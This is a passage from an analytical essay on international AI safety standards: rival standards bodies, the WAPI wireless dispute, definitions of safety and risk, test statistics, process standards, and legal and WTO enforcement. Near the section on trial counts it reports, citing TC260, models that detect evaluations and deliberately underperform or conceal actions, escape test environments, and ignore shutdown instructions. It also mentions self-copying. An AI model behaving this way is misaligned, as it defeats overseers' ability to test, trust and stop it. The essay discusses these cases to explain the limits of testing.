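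Only one of these political studies deals with AI. In *Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence Standard Setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organisations. Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the difference to the organisation's membership, the issue, and the strategic game the members are playing. The contrast is plausible, and it suggests that someone who wants agreement on AI safety should present it to engineers as a measurement problem. But technical bodies tend to have both technical members and technical subjects, so it is hard to tell which factor matters. Von Ingersleben-Seip calls the empirical analysis preliminary.

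### WAPI against 802.11i

An older dispute tests these theories because ISO and the IEC voted on two rival security standards for wireless networks at the same time. One was China's WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). The other was IEEE's 802.11i, which improved the security of Wi-Fi.

*WAPI* (Gao, 2008) traces the Chinese wireless standard of that name to 2001, when a government ministry set up a group to develop something safer than Wi-Fi, whose early encryption was easy to break. In November 2003 the government announced that from December all wireless equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to comply with WAPI. The encryption algorithm was a state secret, and the government let only 11 Chinese companies use it, so foreign manufacturers would have had to reach an agreement with one of them, often a competitor.

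Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. Three senior US officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to China's vice-premiers to complain. In April 2004 China suspended the requirement indefinitely and agreed to take part in international standards work on wireless encryption. Three months later, partly because of American pressure, it applied to ISO and the IEC to make WAPI an international standard.

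China could have gone to IEEE, which offered several times to consider WAPI's technology. But the rival standard was IEEE's own, and Chinese standards officials believed that Intel dominated the organization, according to *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. Intel had no vote in ISO, where each country had one. China also had a commercial motive for seeking an international standard. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) points out that Chinese companies would have had a head start with the technology and could have licensed it abroad.

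The preliminaries went badly. As Gao recounts, the United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives due to attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out. Both proposals finally went to a fast-track ballot, which ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. Under the rules printed in the Chinese draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), a proposal needed 75% of the votes cast, ignoring abstentions, and the support of two-thirds of the participating members that voted. IT World Canada reported the count from ISO's statement:

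| Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| 802.11i | 24 | 3 | 89% |

WAPI needed 19 of those 25 votes. Gao gives totals of 30 and 31 countries, which probably include abstentions. InformationWeek reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i without saying what total the percentages were based on, but the result is the same whichever count is used.

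In comments attached to their votes, some national bodies objected that China had developed WAPI in a closed process, had not disclosed parts of the technology and had made it incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. Some also mentioned intense lobbying. IEEE had circulated detailed arguments against WAPI during the ballot, and China appealed twice, accusing IEEE of intimidation and conspiracy. The appeals didn't stop ISO/IEC (2006) from publishing 802.11i as an amendment to its own wireless standard.

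The economic model explains part of this. WAPI had little visible appeal, since it didn't work with existing equipment, while IEEE claimed more than 200 million devices capable of using 802.11i. Under the model, a sponsor in that position should choose a body with a demanding reputation and make large concessions. China chose such a body but conceded too little on openness to satisfy the voters. Secrecy also undermined the process by which, in the model, the body discovers a proposal's hidden quality. The national bodies couldn't rule out a back door in an algorithm they hadn't seen, so even an excellent WAPI would have looked risky.

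One defeat can't refute the model, since a sponsor who chooses perfectly still loses 30% of the time in the example above. China's actions at home are harder to reconcile with the model, because the sponsor controlled some of the users. In December 2005, with the ballot still open, the government told its departments to give priority to domestic wireless technology when buying equipment. The day before voting closed, *People's Daily* quoted an official who said that WAPI would be widely used in China whatever ISO decided.

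China didn't give up on ISO either, and in 2009 it proposed WAPI again as a new ISO/IEC project. IEEE 802 (2009), the committee responsible for Wi-Fi standards, replied that the papers China cited didn't reveal any flaw in the mandatory security features of the current standard, and again invited China to bring the work to IEEE. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) extends the theory to sellers who try a demanding certifier first and lower their ambitions if it rejects them. Those sellers pick a certifier that keeps its rejections quiet, whereas everyone in the industry knew about WAPI's rejection.

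The political theories explain WAPI no better than the economic one does. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal would expect China to have started with IEEE, the institution already in charge, but it started with a national mandate and turned to ISO after the mandate failed. Their theory fits what came later better, because China organised 22 domestic companies and institutions into an alliance but never founded a rival international body. Busch's point about future usefulness fits well, because WTO rules favour national regulations that follow international standards, so a win in ISO would have made it easier for China to bring back its mandate. Morse and Keohane would look for a coalition and a credible alternative. China had a large home market, but chipmakers could refuse to supply it, and only eight countries voted for WAPI.

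Von Ingersleben-Seip's account has the most difficulty explaining the WAPI case. A highly technical subject went to a technical body, yet the Chinese delegation walked out twice. This suggests that engineers stop cooperating across borders once a large market or national security depends on the answer, though a dispute over Wi-Fi can't refute a study of AI. Other national standards have taken a similar route. Slides from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2013) describe a recurring pattern in which a national standard goes to ISO or the ITU for fast-track approval and nobody checks whether it conflicts with existing work at the IETF or IEEE.

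### Why AI safety fits the model badly

In the economic model, approval from a body that approves everything doesn't help a weak proposal, because users want quality and know that such approval is no evidence of it. Companies that would adopt an AI safety test, by contrast, pay to run it, while other people suffer much of the harm if it misses something. These companies may well prefer a test that their products are sure to pass, so a lenient body would suit them. Its leniency becomes a disadvantage only if customers, insurers or regulators look into how the test won approval.

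Legal compulsion has a similar effect. If a law already requires companies to use whatever a particular body approves, the companies' opinion of the proposal no longer matters, so the sponsor with $a=-0.3$ can return to the body that endorses everything and succeed every time. Legislators can prevent this by choosing carefully which bodies they rely on. They then become the users whom the sponsor has to persuade.

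A government may also want no rule at all. The model doesn't cover this case, because its sponsor always wants users to adopt the proposal. In the worked example, someone who wanted the proposal to fail could choose a body with a cutoff of 0.9, which would endorse it only 5% of the time, or a body that endorsed everything, whose approval would convince no one. An opponent of AI safety rules could therefore favour either a very demanding body or a very weak one, and sound constructive in both cases.

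Delay can be nearly as useful. The model does not account for time, but ISO allows a project 36 months to reach its final ballot, and a company that releases several AI models a year might gain a lot from three years without a rule. The company could sincerely support the project in every meeting while asking other bodies to wait for the result.

The desire for status has the opposite effect. A government that wants recognition as a leader in AI gets some of it when a body approves its text, whether or not anyone uses the text. It would care less about persuading users and more about the number of approvals, so it would tend to choose easier bodies than the model predicts.

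States can also pursue the same goal in several bodies at once, as China, the United States and the EU all do on AI. If two bodies judge a proposal independently and each has a 70% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one approves is 91%. If one approves and the other rejects it, and the sponsor advertises only the approval, users will think better of the proposal than they should. They could correct for this if they knew where else the sponsor had applied, but a company that has privately approached three committees has no reason to tell them.

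## What different bodies mean by safe AI, and which texts can be tested

Most official texts on AI define an AI system in the same or nearly the same way, but they differ on what makes one safe, and few include a test that a system could fail. Some start from the harm a system might do to people, others start from the aims of the organisation that runs it, and several only list desirable qualities or known dangers.

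### The definition of an AI system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, wrote the definition of an AI system that many others use. Since November 2023 it has defined one as a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The EU's AI Act follows this closely. NIST adapted the OECD's 2019 version for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023.

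The OECD's two definitions of an AI system differ in a way that matters for safety. The 2019 version refers to "human-defined objectives", while the current one refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which also covers aims that a system picks up from its training data. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary standard, uses the human-defined wording. An engineer would probably overlook the difference, but it might matter to a lawyer if an AI agent had pursued a goal that nobody gave it.

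### Harm to people and effects on objectives

ISO/IEC Guide 51 contains rules for drafting any standard that deals with safety, whatever the product. According to its abstract, the Guide applies to the safety of people, property and the environment (ISO/IEC, 2014). It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

*Risk and Safety*, a page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence, treats that combination as multiplication. The Guide's wording is looser, and the difference matters for very large risks. Under multiplication, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths counts the same as one certain death, but a committee concerned about catastrophes might well want to count the first as worse.

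A safe product can still carry some risk under this definition, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The Guide ties that decision to the current values of society. IEC's vocabulary for electrical energy storage uses the same definition of safety, and its entry *EES system freedom from risk that is not tolerable* leaves the limit to be set "case by case".

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk very differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. The objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment, so it can weigh its own aims against the harm it might cause.

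A company might want to add a feature to a chatbot with two million users. It expects the feature to earn $10 million a year and to cause 20 serious injuries a year, which its lawyers think would cost $3 million to settle. If the company's objectives are purely financial, an assessment under ISO 31000 can weigh the $3 million against the $10 million and treat the feature as an opportunity. Under Guide 51, the risk is 20 serious injuries a year, whatever the feature earns, and the company or a regulator then has to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

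The benefits can be considered at that second step. The IEC's entry describes safety work as a search for the best balance among several factors, some of them non-technical. Guide 51 therefore permits trade-offs, but whoever uses it has to state the harm before weighing anything against it. Defenders of ISO 31000 could reply that a company is free to make its users' safety an objective. ISO/IEC 23894 encourages this by including safety and fairness among the objectives an organisation might consider and drawing attention to effects on individuals and society. However, the company still chooses how much weight to give these concerns.

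ISO/IEC 22989 combines both approaches, taking its definition of safety from Guide 51 and its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Together, these definitions mean that an AI system is safe if it is free from intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives, but it is unclear whose objectives those are.

The AI Act uses Guide 51's definition of risk almost unchanged but protects more. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. If a recruitment program rejects qualified women, it injures nobody and damages no property, so the result isn't harm under Guide 51's definition. The Act still requires the provider to manage the risk of such discrimination.

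NIST's framework is somewhere in between. It measures risk by the probability and size of an event's consequences and, like ISO 31000, allows those consequences to be positive. Its description of safety is closer to Guide 51's, in that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". NIST leaves the organisation using the framework to decide how much risk is tolerable.

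### Definitions by list

Under IEEE 7000, the first in a series of standards on ethics in technology, designers start by finding out which values matter to the people a system affects, then turn those values into design requirements. A team could follow the standard carefully, conclude that dignity matters most and never calculate the probability of an injury. Other standards in the series cover transparency, fail-safe design and human well-being.

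UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted without a vote in March 2024, describes safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, among other qualities. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States led the resolution and China co-sponsored it. Agreement was probably easier because no delegation had to accept a way of measuring any of these qualities.

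China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version of its safety framework every year since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), divides risks into flaws in the technology, dangers that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. TC260 grades risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), a law professor interviewed by China Central Television said the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

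A list of AI safety risks can include almost anything. TC260's list, for example, includes certain countries' use of export controls to cut off chips, software and services, which it classes as a supply-chain risk. A Chinese company's loss of access to American chips therefore counts as an AI safety risk, although the American officials responsible would say the controls protect national security.

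Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The official English title of China's national standard for generative AI refers to "security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead chose "safety" in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), because they thought the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. A Chinese delegation could therefore present the same requirements to an international committee on either security or safety without changing the Chinese text.

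### Loss of control, content and military use

TC260's text deals most directly with loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. One of its five principles is that AI should always remain under human control, and it describes reported cases of models that kept working after a user told them to shut down. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in the previous version of the text.

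The AI Act deals with the subject less directly. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, and a recital (an explanatory passage without legal force of its own) mentions problems of control. The supporting code of practice names loss of control as a risk that companies should assess. ISO/IEC 22989 only defines a term, calling a system "controllable" if a human or another outside agent can intervene in its operation. NIST recommends having a way to switch off systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use.

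Content security means keeping forbidden material out of a system's output. China's generative AI standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, damage to the national image, discrimination and breach of copyright. The list omits loss of control, so a model that secretly copied itself to another server would still do well if its answers contained no forbidden material. A chatbot that criticised the government could fail, even though it would pose no risk of injury under Guide 51.

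The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN resolution covers only the "non-military domain". The ISO and IEC definitions don't exclude military AI, but they fit weapons badly because a weapon that works as intended causes harm.

| Text | Loss of control | Content security | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | No specific provision | Outside its definition of harm | No exclusion |
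| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Automation is one source of risk | Only if the organisation makes it an objective | No exclusion |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Defines "controllable" | No specific provision | No exclusion |
| EU AI Act | Covered for the most capable general-purpose models | Labels for deepfakes; illegal or false content as a possible systemic risk | Excluded if the use is exclusively military |
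| NIST framework | Ways to disengage or deactivate systems | Violent, hateful and false content, in a 2024 companion guide | No exclusion |
| TC260 framework | A main principle | Includes illegal output | No heading on it in the table of contents |
| IEEE 7000 series | Partly, through fail-safe design | Not a main subject | Not a main subject |
| UN resolution 78/265 | Human oversight of decisions, but not loss of control by name | Encourages labelling of AI-made content | Excluded |

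Siddiqui and colleagues found more common ground than the table suggests. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and judged that the two countries overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. They graded the overlap themselves and settled disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how consistently they coded the documents. They finished their analysis in June 2024 and note that the Trump administration has since avoided the word "safety".

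The result is believable, but it only concerns which subjects the documents raise. Two governments can both worry about reliability and still disagree about how often a system may fail, and they don't have to settle that disagreement until they write a test.

### The five parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement specifies what to test, the property that matters, the method of measurement, the threshold and the rule for passing. The company with the cyberattack test already has a property (whether the model gives attackers usable help) and a method of measuring it. It would still have to name the version of the model and set a threshold, such as a failure rate below 1%. The rule for passing would set the number of trials, the number of failures allowed and whether the company could retest a model that failed.

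ISO/IEC 42001 has all five parts only if it is used to test a company. Besides assessing risks, the company must write an AI policy, consider how its systems affect people and society, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. An annex contains 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life of a system from design to retirement. The company decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

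One of those controls requires the company to define how it will test its AI systems and what criteria it will use. An auditor can confirm that the criteria exist and that staff applied them, but the standard doesn't specify what they should be. A company that tolerates a 0.1% failure rate and one that tolerates 10% could both hold the certificate. The EU has asked for different standards to support its AI Act, partly for reasons like this.

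ISO/IEC's technical documents deal more directly with AI systems. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, published in 2020, gives guidance on testing software that contains AI. The formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2, part of the robustness series, can show definitively whether a network is robust to a given set of perturbations. But the user chooses the perturbations, and a company could choose ones so small that almost any network would pass.

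Schiff (2026) drew on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. Schiff notes that the ISO/IEC reports on robustness and bias create expectations about performance but often don't set numerical thresholds. This is reasonable for reports meant to survey methods, but it becomes a problem if a buyer treats a reference to the robustness report as proof that a system is robust.

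Under IEEE's certification scheme, CertifAIEd, an assessor examines evidence about an AI product, and a certifier grants or withholds the mark. The criteria concern transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. An assessor can decide whether a company explains its system well enough, but this requires more judgement than counting failures. A product could also earn the mark for transparency even if its maker warns that it sometimes gives dangerous advice.

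The ITU's F.748.44 is a Recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. According to the clause list in *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), it covers six properties: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Evaluators can score a model's answers automatically or by hand. The ITU's web page *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes a corresponding framework with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and levels of difficulty.

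No clause heading in F.748.44 mentions safety, and neither the clause list nor the official summary mentions a pass mark. In the summary, ITU says the benchmark is for comparing models, improving them and helping users choose between them, which requires a score but not a pass mark. Four of the six properties are abilities, and a higher score for reasoning could make a model more useful to an attacker. ITU approved the text on 16 March 2025 under its alternative process, which is for Recommendations without policy or regulatory implications. That route suits a benchmark for comparing products but would be harder to defend for a definition of safe AI.

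A companion Recommendation, F.748.77, adds security to the list of things to assess. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes the Recommendation's workflow, which runs from analysing the assessment's purpose to possibly publishing the results. The two Recommendations are among more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress, that the ITU counts in its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). F.748.44 may still take on an unusual role. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports that a state-backed Chinese institute is leading an effort to build a testing system on it.

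| Text | Thing tested | Property | Method | Threshold | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Conformity with the standard | Audit | None for AI systems; the company sets its own | Yes, for the company |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Software containing AI | Various | Guidance on techniques | None | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Neural networks | Robustness | Survey of methods | None | None |
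| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural networks | Stability and related properties | Mathematical proof | The user sets the limits | Only after the user sets the limits |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product or service | Transparency, accountability, privacy, bias | Assessor reviews evidence | Criteria that need judgement | Yes |
| ITU F.748.44 | Foundation models | Four abilities, reliability and robustness | Test questions, scored automatically or by hand | None in the summary or clause list | None in the summary or clause list |
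| China's generative AI standard | A generative AI service | Absence of 31 risks in its output | At least 2,000 test questions | 90% of sampled output | Yes |

China's generative AI standard shows that a national agency can write a requirement with all five parts. At least 90% of the output that testers sample must be free of all 31 risks. The company has to update its question bank every month and include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, mostly political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14.

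A chatbot could avoid producing forbidden content by refusing every question, so the standard also tests whether it refuses the right ones. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history.

A service can meet the 90% threshold while failing every question on some risks. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions and the testers use all of them, a service can give unacceptable answers to 200 and still pass. Those 200 could be all 50 questions on each of four risks: terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and gender discrimination. A separate threshold for each risk would prevent this.

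### How many trials a test needs

Our company wants to show that its model gives usable help with a cyberattack less than 1% of the time. It runs a number of trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To claim 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials that a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

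$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

It therefore needs 299 trials. Lowering the permitted rate tenfold requires about ten times as many trials, so a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 and a limit of one in a million needs about three million.

Good models often fail this test. A model with a 0.5% failure rate comfortably meets the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The company could ask for a rule that allows one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same 95% confidence. It might also ask to repeat the test after a bad result, which is more dangerous because the 95% means very little without a limit on attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes about one time in 20, so with 14 attempts on fresh prompts it has about an even chance of passing at least once.

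The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the company writes ten prompts and rewords each about 30 times. If the model reacts the same way to every version of a prompt, the company has in effect run only ten trials. Ten successes can rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

Even a test with independent prompts can give the wrong result if the prompts don't represent real use. For example, a model might fail on 0.1% of ordinary questions but 40% of the time when users try hard to trick it. If 95% of users ask ordinary questions and the other 5% try to trick it, the overall failure rate is about 2.1%, more than twice the limit. Yet if the testers use only ordinary questions, the model has a 74% chance of passing. Adding more ordinary questions would only make the estimated failure rate for ordinary users more precise.

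Nobody can predict everything users will ask a general-purpose model, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A test can therefore support a claim that a model is safe for a stated set of uses, such as answering patients' questions at a hospital, much better than a claim that it is safe in general.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. TC260 describes models that noticed they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions to get a better result. A model that fails 5% of the time in real use, but recognises every test and behaves well in it, will record no failures in 299 trials or any larger number. TC260 also mentions models that broke out of their test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. A standard could require testers to disguise the test, or to monitor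 the model in use as well, but neither step restores the formula's guarantee. The testers would also need evidence that the model hadn't recognised the disguised test.

Publishing the prompts makes this worse, because developers can train a model to handle them. Keeping them secret protects the test but prevents others from checking whether it is fair. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the TC260 framework from China's national radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes tests that change as the technology does. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. Changing the tests makes it harder to prepare for a particular one, but it also makes a model's scores hard to compare from one year to the next.

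### The case for process standards

Schiff distinguishes standards that prescribe a procedure from standards that prescribe a result. A standard for results lets companies find the best way to achieve them, but companies can also game it. A procedure is easier to verify, though companies may follow it only superficially. Many standards combine the two. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are mainly about procedure.

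When nobody agrees on how to measure a danger, procedures may be all a standards body can sensibly require. No standard test measures how likely a model is to escape human control. A committee could invent one, but a poor test might do more harm than none, because companies would train models to pass it and buyers would trust the score. An auditor can already check whether a company keeps records of incidents, limits what its models have permission to do, has appointed someone with the power to stop a release, and practises shutting systems down.

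Aviation regulators accept a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems only if they expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single aircraft. Regulators therefore rely heavily on how engineers design, review and test flight software. Engineers write that software to a detailed specification and can trace each part of the code to a requirement. A careful process gives weaker evidence about a language model, because developers train the model and nobody can trace its behaviour in the same way.

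A process standard also lets the company make the difficult decision about how much risk to accept. In the chatbot example, a company could assess the risk of 20 serious injuries, record its reasons for accepting it, have a manager sign the assessment and satisfy an auditor at every step. This partly explains why process standards attract wide support. American, Chinese and European delegates can all agree that companies should assess risks, because each side can keep its own idea of acceptable risk.

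A process standard can also delay the development of better measures, since a company that already holds a certificate has less reason to pay for research into a test it might fail. China has a detailed test for forbidden content, but safety guardrails are harder to measure. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, said in the radio article that the country still lacked routine professional tests of them. Some work on measurement continues anyway. In July 2026 China began work on a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the Chinese research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Some AI companies have also proposed measures of their own.

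Until better tests exist, a standards body could require companies to publish the tests they use, the failure rates they accept and the results. Each company would still choose its own threshold, and some would choose badly. But a hospital comparing two chatbots could see if one developer accepted ten times as many dangerous answers as the other.

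## How a standard or declaration becomes binding

If SC 42 publishes the company's cyberattack test as an International Standard, nobody has to run it yet. Governments can write a standard into law, as Kerry explains in *Small yards, big tents* (2024). Buyers, insurers, judges and trade rules can also give it force, sometimes without a legislative vote.

### Reference in law

A legislature could order every developer to pass the standard's test, or it could impose a general duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent help with cyberattacks, and give an advantage to developers that pass. In the EU, that advantage is a presumption of conformity. A developer that ignores the standard can still sell its model, but must show by other means that it has met the duty. A regulator can overturn the presumption with evidence.

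Some American states have offered a legal defence instead. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act gave this defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations and followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect. Since January 2026, Texas has offered a similar defence to companies that discover their own violations and substantially comply with NIST's guide to generative AI or another recognised framework.

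Texas law refers to the most recent version of the NIST guide, so NIST can change the terms of the defence by revising the guide. Someone who dislikes those terms could lobby NIST instead of the Texas legislature. NIST has already faced similar pressure from the Trump administration, whose July 2025 AI Action Plan called on it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework. Federal agencies avoid the problem by naming a particular edition when they write a standard into a regulation, but a fixed edition of an AI test soon goes out of date.

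California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards in it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law thus makes a company's own commitments binding, though the company still chooses what risks to accept. State laws like this one may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

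### Buyers, insurers and courts

A hospital can make a standard binding on a supplier without a law by requiring the cyberattack test in its purchase contract. If the supplier delivers a model that failed the test, the hospital can sue. Governments can do the same on a larger scale. A developer can refuse these terms, but losing a defence ministry's contract may cost it more than a fine would.

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether a test works. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim, which costs an insurer $1 million a year on average. If developers that pass the test have only a 1% chance, the insurer can offer them a discount of up to $500,000. A developer offered $400,000 off will run a test that costs $100,000. An insurer that relied on a useless test would lose money on every discount, so it has more reason than the developer to avoid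 a lenient standards body. In the 1890s, US fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. They could learn from many small fires, but insurers have little data on AI disasters and may refuse to cover the largest ones.

Contracts and insurance work best when someone is buying a product. Cihon argues that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other work far from the market. When a company uses a model only inside its own laboratory, no outside customer can demand a test, even if the model's escape would endanger people elsewhere.

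Courts can use a standard after something has gone wrong. An injured person who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The developer can point to its compliance, but this may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat company lost because its tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

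Certification has similar limits with regulators. CEP's *Technical Standards in Services and Trade Governance* gives the example of a company certified to ISO 27001, the information-security standard, and its privacy extension. A regulator could still find that the company had broken EU privacy law.

### What the WTO agreement requires

Trade law can push a government toward a standard it voted against. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations when those standards exist or are about to be completed. A government can depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective. Locks (2023) lists parallel duties for testing and certification procedures and for national standards.

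Under Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, WTO judges presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows the relevant international standard and pursues an objective named in the Agreement, such as safety or national security. Another country can still try to prove otherwise. China wanted this advantage when it took WAPI, its wireless security standard, to ISO.

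The Agreement does not list international standards bodies. In 2000, the committee that oversees it, which includes all WTO members, adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the concerns of developing countries. Two disputes have since clarified which bodies qualify.

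In *EC–Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. The Codex Alimentarius, an international food standards body, also allowed the name for Peru's species if the label added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. According to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*, the EU objected that only a few countries had approved the Codex standard.

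The WTO Appellate Body, then the highest court for trade disputes, ruled for Peru. It held that a Codex standard could count as an international standard even if Codex had not adopted it by consensus. It also held that the duty to use such standards applied to European rules written before the WTO existed, and that a regulation that contradicted a standard could not be "based" on it. But the complaining country had to prove that the standard would achieve the regulator's objectives.

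Ten years later, *US–Tuna II* concerned the American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico wanted the United States to use the definition from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty on tuna fishing. Countries could join the AIDCP only if its members invited them, but Mexico called the invitation a formality.

The WTO Appellate Body disagreed and ruled that the AIDCP was not an international standardizing body. Such a body needs recognised activities in standardization, and its membership must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage of a standard's development and without discrimination in law or in practice. A body that admits members by invitation can still qualify if it automatically invites any country that asks to join. The judges also gave the six principles of 2000 more weight than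 before, treating them as an agreement between WTO members that can guide how judges read the treaty.

Other parts of the ruling made it easier for new bodies to qualify as standardizing bodies. They need not be formal organisations, and standards need not be their main work. *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary on the case, notes that a body can qualify with a single standard, but that judges will look closely at whether it is recognised and open to all.

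### Which AI bodies would qualify

ISO and the IEC have the strongest claim, partly because the WTO agreement takes much of its vocabulary from an ISO/IEC guide. The ITU's claim is nearly as good. Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to ISO, the IEC or the ITU, so a literal reading of "at least all Members" might disqualify all three. A panel would probably try hard to avoid that conclusion.

A country that objects to a standard could also cite discrimination in practice, such as visa refusals, as evidence that the process wasn't open. During the WAPI dispute, the United States refused visas to Chinese delegates, which kept them out of a meeting that ISO's rules entitled them to attend.

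IEEE's status as an international standards body is the most disputed. The EU's regulation on standardisation names only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international bodies. The United States has long argued that any body that follows the six principles can qualify. The ICC takes a similarly broad view, listing IEEE, the IETF and the European telecommunications body ETSI alongside those three. IEEE admits companies and individuals from around the world but gives national bodies no special role, and no WTO ruling has settled whether such a body counts as international.

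CEN and CENELEC would fail the openness requirement because they limit full membership to European national bodies, and NIST and TC260 would fail it because they are national. The OECD chooses its members, which makes it look much like the AIDCP, and a network of AI safety institutes that admitted only invited countries would have the same difficulty. The UN General Assembly is nearly universal but has no recognised activity in technical standards. A new UN committee that was open to every WTO member and wrote one widely supported test might do better than any of these bodies.

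The company with the cyberattack test therefore gains more from publishing it through SC 42 than through IEEE. If Brazil later regulates the same danger with a different test, a country whose developers prefer the SC 42 version can ask why Brazil ignored an international standard. If the standard came from IEEE, the two countries would first have to argue about whether it counted as international.

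In practice, the pressure on Brazil might be slight. The WTO agreement covers products and the ways of making them, but not services, so it clearly applies to an AI-based medical device but may not apply to a chatbot that users reach over the internet. *US–Tuna II* and *EC–Sardines* also concerned definitions precise enough that a label could contradict them, but a regulator could set almost any threshold without contradicting an AI standard that has none. ISO/IEC 42001 may not even count as a product standard, because it describes how to manage a company.

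Enforcement is also weak because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government can block a ruling by appealing to it, unless both sides have accepted an alternative. Much of the pressure is therefore diplomatic. Governments notify one another of planned AI rules and raise complaints in the WTO committee. *Navigating the AI Frontier*, a working paper on trade law, examines this practice.

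### China's mandatory standards

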